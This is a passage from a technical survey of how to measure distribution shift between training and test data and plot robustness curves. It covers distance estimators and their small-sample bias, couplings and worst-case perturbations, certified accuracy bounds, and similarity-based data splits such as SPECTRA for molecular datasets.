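Bischoff and colleagues compared real chest X-rays with images from two generative models. One model's images were close to the real ones by sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD and Fréchet distance, but a classifier could still tell them apart easily. The generated images had flaws such as faulty text annotations. The team also compared measured and simulated decision times, which are single numbers. There, the classifier's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level, while the sliced Wasserstein distance and MMD showed a difference. Classifier accuracy is therefore not always the most sensitive measure.

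### Bias from small samples

Many distance estimates are too high when the samples are small. With 1,000 samples from each dataset in the 10,000-coordinate example, even the best pairing would leave paired samples nearly 140 apart, whether or not the data had shifted. The true Wasserstein-2 distance is 0 without the shift and 10 with it.

According to *Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions* (2020), the error of the estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/p), where n is the number of samples and p is the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples in two dimensions but 1,024 times as many in ten. The rate for energy distance does not depend on the dimension, which *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (2026) describes as one of energy distance's main practical advantages. However, even a stable estimate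 can miss a shift if the true value is tiny, as MMD² is in the second column of the table.

The Fréchet distance has a similar problem because it needs a full covariance matrix. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the bias of the usual estimate can be proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of samples. Inception has 2,048 features, so d² is about 4.2 million, far more than the number of images in most test sets.

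The bias can produce different estimates for equally distant test sets. Suppose the test sets from two hospitals are both at a true Fréchet distance of 10 from the training data, and the bias is 2,000/n, where n is the number of test images. The estimate would be 14 for a hospital with 500 images and 10.4 for one with 5,000. Equal sample sizes remove this difference, but the bias also depends on the data. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the usual estimate tends to rank two distributions in the wrong order even with equal sample sizes, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

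*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reduces the bias by computing FID at several sample sizes, plotting it against 1/n and extending the line to 1/n = 0. If the estimate is 12 with 1,000 images and 11 with another 2,000, the corrected value is 2 × 11 − 12 = 10, because doubling the sample halves the bias. Chen and colleagues developed versions that also remove higher-order terms such as 1/n². On generated ImageNet pictures, one version was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight-line method was with 50,000. Their theory assumes that one of the two distributions is known exactly, which is reasonable for a very large training set but not for two small hospital datasets.

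MMD has a simple unbiased estimate, which leaves out each sample's similarity to itself. This estimate can be slightly negative, and rounding negative values up to zero before averaging would bias the average.

### Units and representation

Like norms, the Wasserstein distance, energy distance and Fréchet distance depend on the units of each column, so the columns of tabular data have to be put on a common scale first. Rescaling is unnecessary for total variation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence because any reversible transformation of the inputs leaves them unchanged, but the classifiers and density estimates used to approximate them may still require it.

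Most image and text comparisons use features from a neural network instead of raw data. Features discard information, so two image datasets with different pixels may have identical features. This loss can lower the total variation or the Kullback-Leibler divergence but not raise either, as the 2023 review by Stolte and colleagues explains for a family of measures that includes both. Wasserstein distances can rise or fall, because a network can stretch small differences as well as remove them.

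Inception's features are sensitive to which kinds of objects an image set contains. Bischoff and colleagues compared ImageNet's test images with generated sets that covered only some of its 1,000 classes. A set needed at least 800 classes to match the distances they got by removing images at random. A distance in these features may therefore mostly reflect a change in the mix of classes, even when no new kinds of image appear. FID also changes with how the images were resized and compressed, so the same images stored in different formats at two hospitals could appear to differ.

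For their X-ray comparison, Bischoff and colleagues used CheXzero, a network tuned on chest X-rays. Its features should capture more medically relevant detail than Inception's, although a network trained on images from one hospital may still miss what is unusual about another hospital's images. For text, evaluators can use a language model's features, as MAUVE does.

### Features from the model under test

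Another option is to use the tested model's own features. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, computed the Fréchet distance, MMD and two classifier-based measures mostly on the output of each network's second-to-last layer. These features contain what the model uses for its final decision, so changes that it ignores drop out. (Even so, the Fréchet distance and MMD did not reliably predict accuracy on natural shifts.)

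But the horizontal axis then differs between models. Suppose a new scanner raises the contrast of every image by one standard deviation. The Wasserstein-2 distance is 1 for a model whose only feature is contrast, and 0 for a model whose only feature is the shape of the lungs. Because the same shift has a different distance for each model, comparing the distances they tolerate would be meaningless.

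The scale of the features is also arbitrary. Doubling the outputs of the second-to-last layer and halving the weights that follow leaves every prediction the same, but it doubles the Wasserstein distance and quadruples the Fréchet distance. Standardising the features fixes this, but each model still has different features. To compare models, the evaluator should use one representation for all of them, preferably from a network not among those tested. A model's own features are more useful for finding out which shifts affect that model.

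### Distances that use labels

All the distances so far compare only inputs. An evaluator who has labels for both datasets can instead compare pairs of inputs and labels to detect a conditional shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020, extends the Wasserstein distance to labelled data. Moving a sample (x, y) to (x′, y′) has a cost c given by

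c² = ‖x − x′‖² + W₂²(μ_y, μ_y′),

where μ_y is the distribution of inputs with label y in the first dataset, and μ_y′ is the distribution of inputs with label y′ in the second. *Flowing Datasets with Wasserstein over Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2025) gives this form of the cost. The distance comes from the pairing of samples with the lowest total cost.

For example, suppose patients' severity scores at two hospitals follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first hospital diagnoses pneumonia above a score of 1, and the second above 0. The average score of patients diagnosed with pneumonia is 1.53 at the first and 0.80 at the second. OTDD is positive because patients with the same label have different score distributions at the two hospitals.

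However, OTDD ignores the names of the labels. If the second hospital had the same images and thresholds as the first but swapped "pneumonia" and "healthy" in every record, OTDD would match each group with its identical counterpart under the other name and give a distance of zero. A model trained at the first hospital would get almost every case wrong by the second hospital's labels. Ignoring label names is useful when comparing datasets with unrelated classes, but not when testing a fixed model. If the labels should mean the same thing in both datasets, the evaluator can compute a separate Wasserstein distance for each label and average them, which would detect the swap.

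The 2026 comparison by Stolte and colleagues included changes to the rule that generates the labels. These changes reversed the signs of the rule's coefficients, halved the coefficients or replaced them. Versions of OTDD did best, but none of the label-aware methods detected the changes well. One reason may be that reversing the signs can nearly swap the two classes.

OTDD is also slow to compute, because it needs a Wasserstein distance for every pair of classes as well as the overall pairing. Researchers have proposed faster sliced versions. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) compared two of them with OTDD on splits of three image datasets and found that its own version agreed more closely. But agreement with OTDD does not guarantee that a version is sensitive to swapped labels.

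### An estimation procedure

The following steps put several test sets on one distance axis and show which distances are larger than chance would produce.

1. Fix the representation before looking at the model's performance, and process all the datasets in the same way.
2. Draw the same number of samples, n, from the training data and from each test set.
3. Compute the random-split baseline by drawing two non-overlapping sets of n samples from the training data and measuring the distance between them. Repeat this a few hundred times.
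4. Bootstrap an interval for each test set's distance by resampling both datasets.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with a different kind of measure.

Choosing the representation first prevents the evaluator from trying several and keeping the one that gives the neatest curve. In step 2, the smallest test set limits n. If that set is too small for the chosen measure, using fewer features or a less biased measure is better than giving each test set a different n. Equal sizes also help with detection. In Stolte and colleagues' simulations, most methods performed better when the two datasets were the same size.

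The baseline is the value the measure gives when nothing has shifted. Shifting one coordinate by 0.1, for example, produces a true Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.04. With 1,000 samples per set, two random draws from the same data differ by more than 0.061 in 5% of cases, so an estimate of 0.04 would be within the range expected by chance. The threshold drops to 0.04 at about 2,300 samples per set. Stolte and colleagues likewise set their threshold for detecting a difference at the 95th percentile of results from identical distributions.

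For classifiers, *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) gives a formula for the number of held-out samples at which the 95% interval around the accuracy no longer overlaps the interval around chance. That number is about 100 for an accuracy of 69% and about 9,600 for 52%.

When examples come in groups, random draws have to select groups rather than individual examples. If a hospital took several X-rays of each patient, the evaluator should draw patients instead of images, and should not divide one patient's images between the classifier's training and test data. Otherwise the classifier may recognise patients rather than a difference between datasets. Its accuracy can even fall below 50% if near-duplicates land on opposite sides of a random split and so get different labels, because training on one copy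 teaches it the wrong label for the held-out copy.

A baseline within each test set is also useful, because a more varied dataset can have a higher baseline. When Bischoff and colleagues measured FID on ImageNet, two sets of images without dogs were further apart than a set of dogs and a set without dogs. Subtracting the training baseline would not correct for this, since the bias differs between comparisons. If a test set is too small to supply two sets of n examples, the evaluator can repeat all the measurements with n/2.

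The bootstrap draws samples with replacement, so each resampled dataset contains about 63% of the original samples, some of them several times. This tends to raise measures such as the Wasserstein distance. The spread of the bootstrap values is therefore more useful than their average, which should not replace the original estimate.

The second measure should have different weaknesses from the first. A classifier and energy distance make a good pair, because the classifier can find a difference in a few coordinates but saturates, while energy distance keeps increasing as the datasets move apart. In simulations with up to 50 columns, Stolte and colleagues found that the best single method, a generalisation of energy distance, was close to the best available in almost 70% of scenarios. A combination of four methods raised this to 90%. These figures describe how well the methods detect a difference.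 A measure used as a distance axis must also increase with the size of the shift, and a method that detects differences well may not do this if it saturates.

If the two measures rank the test sets differently, the evaluator should plot the robustness curve once with each. If only the classifier finds a large distance, the evaluator can cover text markers and borders in the images and train it again. A sharp drop in its accuracy would mean that much of the measured distance came from marks unrelated to the diagnosis.

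## How perturbation size and distribution distance are related

Perturbing every sample in a test set changes the set's distribution, so a perturbation has a distribution distance as well as a size. For worst-case perturbations with a fixed size limit, measuring by size or by distribution distance gives the same robustness curve. But distributions can also differ in how often each kind of case occurs, as they can between patients at different hospitals, and perturbation size measures that difference poorly.

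### Couplings

A coupling is a plan for turning one distribution into another. It states how much of the probability, or mass, at each point of the old distribution goes to each point of the new one. Suppose a hospital's patients are half outpatients and half intensive-care patients, and a later group of patients is 90% outpatients. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each kind of patient as a single point, with 10 units between the two points. This coupling turns the old mixture into the new one:

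| | To outpatients | To intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| From outpatients | 50% | 0% |
| From intensive care | 40% | 10% |

Each row adds up to an old share and each column to a new one. Formally, a coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. Other couplings are possible. For example, pairing old and new patients at random would move 45% of the mass from intensive care to outpatients and 5% the other way.

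Several distances are minimums over all couplings, and they differ only in the quantity minimized. For Wasserstein-1 that quantity is the average distance moved, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the table. For total variation it is the share of mass that moves at all, which is 0.4. For Wasserstein-∞ it is the longest distance that any mass moves, which is 10 and would still be 10 if only one patient in a thousand had to change groups.

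### Worst-case perturbations and Wasserstein-∞

Suppose an evaluator changes each image by at most ε. Pairing each original with its altered version gives a coupling that moves no mass further than ε, so the distribution of altered images is within ε of the original distribution in Wasserstein-∞ distance.

Conversely, if a distribution Q is within ε of the original distribution P, some coupling turns P into Q without moving any mass further than ε. The evaluator can alter each image x by drawing x′ at random from the coupling's conditional distribution given x. The altered images then have distribution Q.

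Perturbations of up to ε can therefore produce every distribution within ε and no others, so the worst cases are equal:

E_P[ sup L(x′, y) over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ] = sup E_Q[L(x, y)] over W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε.

Here L is the model's loss, and sup means the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. If L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the left side is the error rate under worst-case perturbations. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) includes an early version of this theorem for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) uses the two-way argument above to prove the theorem for adversaries whose perturbations may be random.

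In the theorem, perturbations don't change labels. A perturbed X-ray keeps its diagnosis, so Q must contain the same share of pneumonia cases as P, and the limit ε applies separately to the pneumonia cases and the healthy ones. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines couplings for any two measures with equal total mass, not only probability distributions, so each class can be coupled separately.

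The equality also requires a technical condition, because the worst-case loss may not have a well-defined average. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, showed that a well-behaved (Borel) set of inputs can stop being Borel when every point within ε of it is added. They proved that the equality holds for inputs that are lists of real numbers whenever the loss is Lebesgue measurable as a function of the input. More general spaces need a stronger condition, called upper semi-analytic. If the loss is also upper semi-continuous, a fixed rule for moving each sample serves the adversary as well as a random one. Ordinary neural networks have measurable losses, so evaluators can usually ignore these conditions.

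A worst-case curve over perturbation size is therefore also a curve over a distribution distance. The five samples from earlier have smallest harmful perturbations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, so worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.1 is 60%. This is also the lowest accuracy on any distribution within Wasserstein-∞ distance 0.1 of those samples when the labels are held fixed.

Other Wasserstein distances allow more damage at the same radius, because they limit an average instead of a maximum. With a Wasserstein-1 limit of 0.1, an adversary can move the five samples by a total of 0.5. Moving one sample by 0.1 and another by 0.3 makes both fail, and the remaining 0.1 is enough to move a third of another sample's mass by 0.3. Together, these changes reduce accuracy to 33%. In general, Pydi and Jog proved that the worst case within a Wasserstein-p distance of ε is at least as bad as the worst case under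 perturbations of size ε.

Couplings also limit how robust any classifier can be. For two equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate under worst-case perturbations is

½(1 − D_ε),

where D_ε is the smallest share of mass that has to move further than 2ε to turn one class into the other. At ε = 0 this share is the total variation. Suppose a measurement has standard deviation 1 in both classes, with means 0 and 1. The best classifier's error is 30.9% without perturbations and 40.1% with worst-case perturbations of 0.25. An error of zero requires the classes to be at least 2ε apart, which matches the limit of half the distance between classes for a fair test.

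### Moving samples and changing their proportions

Even with the theorem, perturbation size and distribution distance are not interchangeable, because perturbation size measures only how far inputs move. When the share of outpatients rises from 50% to 90%, the distribution changes but no new kind of input appears. The table compares this change with one in which the shares stay at 50% but both points move by 0.001.

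| Measure | Outpatients rise from 50% to 90% | Every point moves by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein-∞ | 10 | 0.001 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of new from old | 0.37 | Infinite |

The Wasserstein distances are enormous for the change in proportions and negligible for the tiny movement. The reverse is true of total variation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because after the movement none of the new points coincides with an old one. This extreme result requires a discrete distribution. For a smooth one, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a movement of 0.001 gives a total variation of only 0.0004.

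The change in proportions may even lower the overall error. With the earlier error rates of 5% for outpatients and 20% for intensive care, the overall error falls from 12.5% to 6.5%. A worst-case perturbation curve has to extend to ε = 10 to cover this change, and perturbations of that size could turn any patient's data into any other's. The curve would still give a valid upper limit on the error, but that limit would probably be close to 100%.

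If pneumonia is more common in intensive care than among outpatients, the share of patients with pneumonia falls as the share of outpatients grows. No coupling can match the two distributions while keeping every patient's diagnosis the same, so the distance with labels fixed is infinite and the curve doesn't cover this change.

### The smallest reweighting that changes a result

Evaluators can also start from a requirement and look for the smallest shift that would violate it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies stability measures of this kind among the methods that need no shifted test data.

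Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed such a measure for statistical findings. They reweight the data until an estimate, such as the average effect of a treatment, reaches zero, and look for the reweighted distribution P with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original P₀. The s-value is

s = exp(−KL(P‖P₀)).

A value near 1 means that a tiny reweighting could reverse the sign of the finding, and 0 means that no reweighting can bring the estimate to zero. For the mean of a quantity Z, the search over all distributions reduces to finding the λ that minimises the average of exp(λZ). If Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is exp(−μ²/(2σ²)), which is 0.61 when the mean is one standard deviation from zero and 0.14 when it is two. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on how much shift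 one expects.

The s-value was tested on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have nearly the same regression line. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.002 in all four, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The dataset with an s-value of 0.63 follows a curve, so its slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from.

The s-value can also apply to a model's error rate, with the finding being that the error is below some limit. But if any reweighting is allowed, the result depends only on the original error rate. The cheapest way to raise the error is to give more weight to all misclassified samples equally, whatever they have in common. To go from error e to error r takes a divergence of

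r log(r/e) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − e)).

Two models with the same error rate always get the same score, even if one makes all its mistakes on a single group of patients.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler address a related problem with directional s-values, which allow only the distribution of chosen variables to change. In the hospital example, unrestricted reweighting can raise the error from 12.5% to 18.5% with a divergence of 0.015, giving an s-value of 0.99. If only the shares of outpatients and intensive-care patients can change, 90% of patients must be in intensive care for the error to reach 18.5%. The divergence is then 0.37 and the s-value 0.69. Under this restriction, the error cannot exceed 20%, because neither group has a higher error rate. The directional s-value is more informative here, but only if the evaluator has chosen the variables that will shift.

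### Combining movement and reweighting

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, look for the cheapest combination of movement and reweighting that pushes a model's average loss up to a threshold r. Each sample starts with a weight of 1. The adversary may move its input from x to x′ and change its weight to w, as long as the average weight stays 1. The cost for each sample is

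θ₁ · w · ‖x′ − x‖² + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1),

and changing a label has infinite cost. The stability of the model is the lowest average cost at which the weighted average of the loss reaches r. Repeating the calculation for many values of r traces a worst-case curve, with the cost on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical one.

The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set how heavily movement and reweighting count on the combined scale. Because the average weight is 1, the average of the θ₂ term is θ₂ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old. Increasing the share of outpatients from 50% to 90% by reweighting therefore adds 0.37θ₂, while moving 40% of the mass by 10 units adds 0.4 × 10² × θ₁ = 40θ₁. If both constants are 0.4, these amounts are 0.15 and 16, so the adversary would reweight. Moving every point by 0.001 adds only 0.0000004, and reweighting cannot produce this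 change whatever the value of θ₂. Both changes from the earlier table are therefore small on the combined scale.

When θ₁ is infinite, no sample can move, and the measure reduces to the reweighting approach of Gupta and Rothenhäusler and of Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), who studied how accurately such a measure can be estimated from data. When θ₂ is infinite, the weights stay fixed and only movement counts. This is close to a worst-case perturbation test, but the limit applies to the average squared movement rather than to the movement of each sample, so an adversary can leave most samples alone and move a few a long way.

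Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the difference between reweighting and moving data points with two clouds of 100 points each and a straight decision boundary. They look for the smallest change that raises the average loss from 0.1 to 0.5. When only reweighting is allowed, a few points near the boundary receive most of the weight. When only movement is allowed, many points move a long way. When both are allowed, with a penalty of 0.4 on each, the changes are more moderate and spread more evenly across the data.

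If the loss counts errors, each sample either stays where it is or moves to the nearest point where the model fails. The calculation therefore needs only the size of each sample's smallest harmful perturbation, which is the same quantity a norm-based curve uses. For the five samples above, the smallest movement that raises the error from 20% to 60% shifts one sample by 0.1 and another by 0.3, giving a distance of (0.1² + 0.3²)/5 × θ₁ = 0.02θ₁. Reweighting alone gives a distance of 0.38θ₂.

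### Choosing the exchange rate

In that example, movement has a smaller penalty than reweighting unless θ₁ is more than 19 times θ₂, but this depends on the units of the inputs. If the evaluator switches from centimetres to millimetres, every distance becomes ten times larger, the penalty for movement rises a hundredfold to 2θ₁, and reweighting has the smaller penalty when θ₁ = θ₂. The evaluator has to decide how many units of movement are equivalent to a given change in proportions, preferably from knowledge of the application, because the data cannot determine this. If a sensor's measurement errors are small and well known but the mix of patients varies widely between hospitals, movement should have a large penalty and reweighting a small one.

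The relative penalties for moving and reweighting samples can change which model looks best. Blanchet and colleagues compared three small neural networks that predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had training that emphasised samples with a high loss. Both alternatives were more stable than the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network was the more stable of the two when the penalty for moving samples was low, but the network trained on high-loss samples overtook it when the penalty for reweighting was low. They got similar results for predicting health insurance coverage and deaths from COVID-19. An evaluator who reports a single distance should therefore also report the penalties and the scaling of the inputs, and ideally give results for several ratios of θ₁ to θ₂.

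The measure can also show which input features a model is sensitive to. For the income task, the team used records of 2,000 Californians for training and another 2,000 for evaluation. They set θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25, let only one feature change at a time, and calculated the smallest shift that would raise the error rate to 40%. A column recording whether a person is American Indian was among the five features that needed the smallest shifts. The team then checked accuracy by racial group and found that the network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the worst group. Adversarial training on that one column improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features.

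The group accuracies are the stronger evidence. Several columns together record a person's race, so changing only one of them can produce a record with two races or none. If a small change of this kind alters the model's prediction, that shows the model relies on the column, but not that it treats real people in the group badly.

### Guaranteed curves over Wasserstein distance

A few methods guarantee a minimum accuracy for every distribution up to a given distance, so an evaluator can plot a lower limit on accuracy against distance without any shifted data. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the Wasserstein-1 distance. The method adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Two nearby inputs then produce nearly the same distribution of noisy inputs, so the model's chance of being right cannot differ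 much between them.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the accuracy of this noisy model falls by at most

ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1

at Wasserstein-1 distance d, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof uses a coupling. It pairs each original input with a shifted one, bounds the difference in accuracy for each pair by ψ of the distance between them, and then averages. Because ψ flattens as d grows, the average of ψ over all pairs is no larger than ψ of the average distance. If the noisy model has an accuracy of 80%, the guarantee is about 60% at d = 0.5σ and 42% at d = σ. More noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly but usually lowers the starting accuracy.

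Kumar and colleagues also measured distance on CIFAR-10 by how much the red, green and blue values had been scaled, rather than in pixels, and added noise to the scale factors. For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was fairly close to the measured accuracy of a model trained with such noise, and often higher than that of an ordinary model. In another version, the model is given only one randomly chosen colour channel. Its guaranteed accuracy is 87.1% at every distance, because scaling a single channel has no effect once the image is normalised.

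These guarantees apply only to the model with added noise, and only if labels stay fixed. When distance is measured by colour scaling, two images are infinitely far apart unless one is a recoloured version of the other. The guarantees therefore cover photographs of new objects, or X-rays of new patients, only if those images follow the same distribution as recoloured versions of the original population.

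Pixel distance avoids this restriction, but it is hard to estimate accurately enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution were nearly 140 apart. With σ = 1, the guaranteed accuracy at that distance is zero, even though the distribution has not shifted.

### Guaranteed curves over Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which compares the densities of two distributions at each point:

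H(P, Q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(z) − √q(z))² dz).

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here z is an input together with its label, so the guarantee also covers changes in diagnosis. It needs no added noise and no access to the inside of the model, only its error rate e on the original distribution. For any distribution within Hellinger distance H, the error is at most

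e + 2(1 − H²)√(a e(1 − e)) + a(1 − 2e), where a = H²(2 − H²),

as long as H² ≤ 1 − √e. At that limit the bound reaches 100%. In practice Weber and colleagues estimate e from a sample and adjust the bound so that it holds with 99% probability. They drew such curves for networks as large as an ImageNet classifier, where earlier methods based on Wasserstein distance were impractical because they required a limit on how quickly the network's output can change.

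In the hospital example, H is 0.325 and a is 0.2. With an original error of 12.5%, the formula guarantees an error of no more than 54%. The actual error is 6.5% if outpatients rise to 90% and 18.5% if intensive-care patients do. The bound is far above both, but it is the lowest possible for that distance, because one distribution at that distance does have an error of 54%. That distribution makes every misclassified sample 4.3 times as common, which no plausible change at the hospital would do.

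The table shows how the two kinds of guarantee apply to the earlier pair of changes. The Wasserstein bound uses noise with σ = 1, and we assume that pneumonia is equally common in both groups of patients.

| Change | Wasserstein-1: largest fall in accuracy | Hellinger: highest error, starting from 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients rise from 50% to 90% | 95 percentage points | 54% |
| Every point moves by 0.001 | 0.04 percentage points | 100% (no guarantee) |

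Weber and colleagues compared their bounds with measured errors on 100,000 random changes in class proportions for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp reviews. The errors stayed within the bounds, with a clear gap between the two. The gap arises partly because random changes are unlikely to be the worst ones, and partly because the bounds also have to cover every other kind of shift of the same size.

The bounds were much tighter on handwritten digits whose colours predicted the class. The team replaced a share of the digits with colour-reversed ones, so that a classifier relying on colour got them wrong. If a classifier is right on every original digit and wrong on every reversed one, its true error and the bound both equal the share of reversed digits. This is nearly the worst case that the bound allows for, so the bound should be tight.

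Applying the bound to a real shift requires knowing the Hellinger distance, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from data as largely an open problem. When two datasets are easy to tell apart, a rough estimate is enough to show that the bound gives no guarantee. For example, if a classifier can tell two hospitals' images apart with 99% accuracy, the Hellinger distance between them is at least 0.89, and a model with an original error of 12.5% has no guarantee beyond a distance of 0.80.

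When only the class proportions change, the distance is easy to calculate, but the bound is unnecessary because the new error can be calculated from the error rate for each class. Suppose pneumonia rises from 10% to 20% of cases, and a model misclassifies 23% of pneumonia cases and 3% of healthy ones. The original error is 5%, and the Hellinger bound on the new error is 12.9%. Reweighting the two error rates gives the new error itself, 0.2 × 23% + 0.8 × 3% = 7%.

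## Ordering real test sets by similarity to the training data

To draw a robustness curve from unaltered data, an evaluator needs test sets at several distances from the training data. Evaluators often have only one dataset, but they can split it in several ways. In a random split, many test items have a close match in the training set. Keeping similar items on the same side of the split makes the test items less similar to anything in the training set. The evaluator can make a series of such splits, each with less similarity between test and training items than the one before, and use that similarity as the curve's horizontal axis.

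Ordering test sets by similarity to the training data works well in chemistry and biology, which have standard ways to score the similarity of two molecules. A molecular fingerprint records which small structures a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints, also called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of structures that both molecules contain divided by the number that at least one contains. If one molecule has 40 structures, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

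A test molecule and its nearest neighbour in the training set are separate molecules and may have different correct labels, unlike a blurred X-ray and its original. Similarity to the nearest neighbour also depends on the size of the training set, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match.

### Splits with less and less overlap

*Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPECTRA, a method for making such a series. The evaluator first chooses a property that is likely to affect how well a model generalises on the task. For example, a protein's three-dimensional structure is a suitable property for predicting how each part of it folds, but the number of adenines in a DNA sequence is not suitable for predicting where proteins bind to it.

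The evaluator also needs a rule for when two samples share the property. For datasets of different proteins, Ektefaie and colleagues aligned each pair of sequences and set the limit at 30% sequence identity. For datasets of mutants, where a single mutation can matter, two samples share the property if they have at least one mutation in common. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Draw a graph in which every sample is a node and an edge joins every two samples that share the property.
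2. Put the samples in random order. Keep the first one and delete each of its neighbours with probability s.
3. Do the same with the next remaining sample, and continue to the end of the list.
4. Divide the samples that remain into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
5. Train a new model on the training set and measure its performance on the test set.
6. Repeat for values of s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with three random splits at each value.

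Ektefaie and colleagues define overlap as the share of test samples that share the property with at least one training sample. Overlap falls as s increases from 0 to 1. At s = 0 the procedure deletes nothing, so the result is an ordinary random split. At s = 1 no two remaining samples share the property.

They plot performance against s and summarize it by the area under the curve, which depends on the scale of the axis. s is a setting of the procedure, and the same value can give different overlaps in different datasets. At s = 0.475, the overlap was 71% in one protein dataset and 52% in another. Curves for different datasets are therefore easier to compare when the axis shows the overlap itself.

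Existing benchmarks usually provide one or a few splits, and Ektefaie and colleagues argue that each split is a single point on the curve. In a benchmark for recognising distantly related proteins, the split by protein family had an overlap of 97%, and the split by superfamily, a broader group, had 71%. The accuracy of two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a CNN, halved from the family split to the superfamily split. Folds are broader still, but the split by fold had an overlap of 81%, so the name of a split doesn't reliably indicate how different its training and test sets are.

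The curves can also reveal a weakness that a random split hides. A logistic regression that predicts whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug rifampicin had an AUROC above 0.9 at s = 0 but 0.5, or chance level, at s = 1. A few common mutations cause most resistance, and the model had learned nothing that helped with the rare ones. Commercial tests based on the common mutations later misclassified resistance in regions where other mutations are more frequent. The area under the model's curve was still 0.86, so an evaluator looking only at the area could have missed the problem.

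### Signs of a missing property

If the chosen property captures what makes a test set difficult, splits with the same s should give similar results, and performance should not improve as overlap falls. Ektefaie and colleagues treat large variation between such splits, or performance that improves as overlap falls, as a sign that another property matters.

For example, the AUROC of a CNN that predicts rifampicin resistance varied widely across splits with the same s, with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.10 at each of the three highest values of s. Most resistance mutations lie in a short stretch of one gene, so the team compared their positions in the training and test sets. They added the gap between the two sets' highest positions to the gap between their lowest. If training mutations run from position 1 to 15 and test mutations from 10 to 23, the result is 8 + 9 = 17.

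The CNN tended to do worse when this number was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.51 at s = 0.9. The protein language model ESM2 had no such decline, perhaps because it processes 512 positions at a time and the CNN processes 12. This explanation is plausible, but the team looked for it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other data.

Splitting the task data controls only part of the overlap between a pretrained model's training data and the test set. ESM2 was pretrained on a database of more than 60 million clusters of protein sequences, which may include close relatives of the test proteins. Across five tasks, the area under its curve had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the task's similarity to that database. This comparison is imperfect because three tasks are scored by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, and two by rank correlation, where guessing scores 0. But a second analysis,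 with four other protein models and five other datasets, gave the same correlation.

### Different definitions of overlap

Researchers who use SPECTRA measure overlap in different ways. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025), which applied the method to patients' records, reverses the definition and uses the share of training samples that are similar to at least one test sample. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, average the Tanimoto similarity between every training molecule and every test molecule.

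These definitions can give very different numbers. Suppose there are 80 training samples and 20 test samples. One training sample has a similarity of 1 to every test sample, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The original definition gives an overlap of 100%, the reversed one gives 1.25%, and the average similarity is 0.0125. Only the original definition shows that every test sample has a close match that the model could copy.

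Reimer and colleagues compared random splits with two splits that chemists often use as harder tests. A scaffold split keeps molecules with the same core ring structure together. A UMAP split reduces the fingerprints to two dimensions, sorts the molecules into seven clusters and tests on one of them. In three of eight datasets, the average similarity between training and test molecules in these splits didn't differ significantly from that in a random split. In all eight, both splits had about as much overlap as SPECTRA splits with s between 0 and 0.2.

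Scaffold splits may leave overlap between the training and test sets because changing one atom in a ring creates a new scaffold, so almost identical molecules can end up on opposite sides of the split. Datasets with fewer molecules per scaffold had more overlap (rank correlation −0.88).

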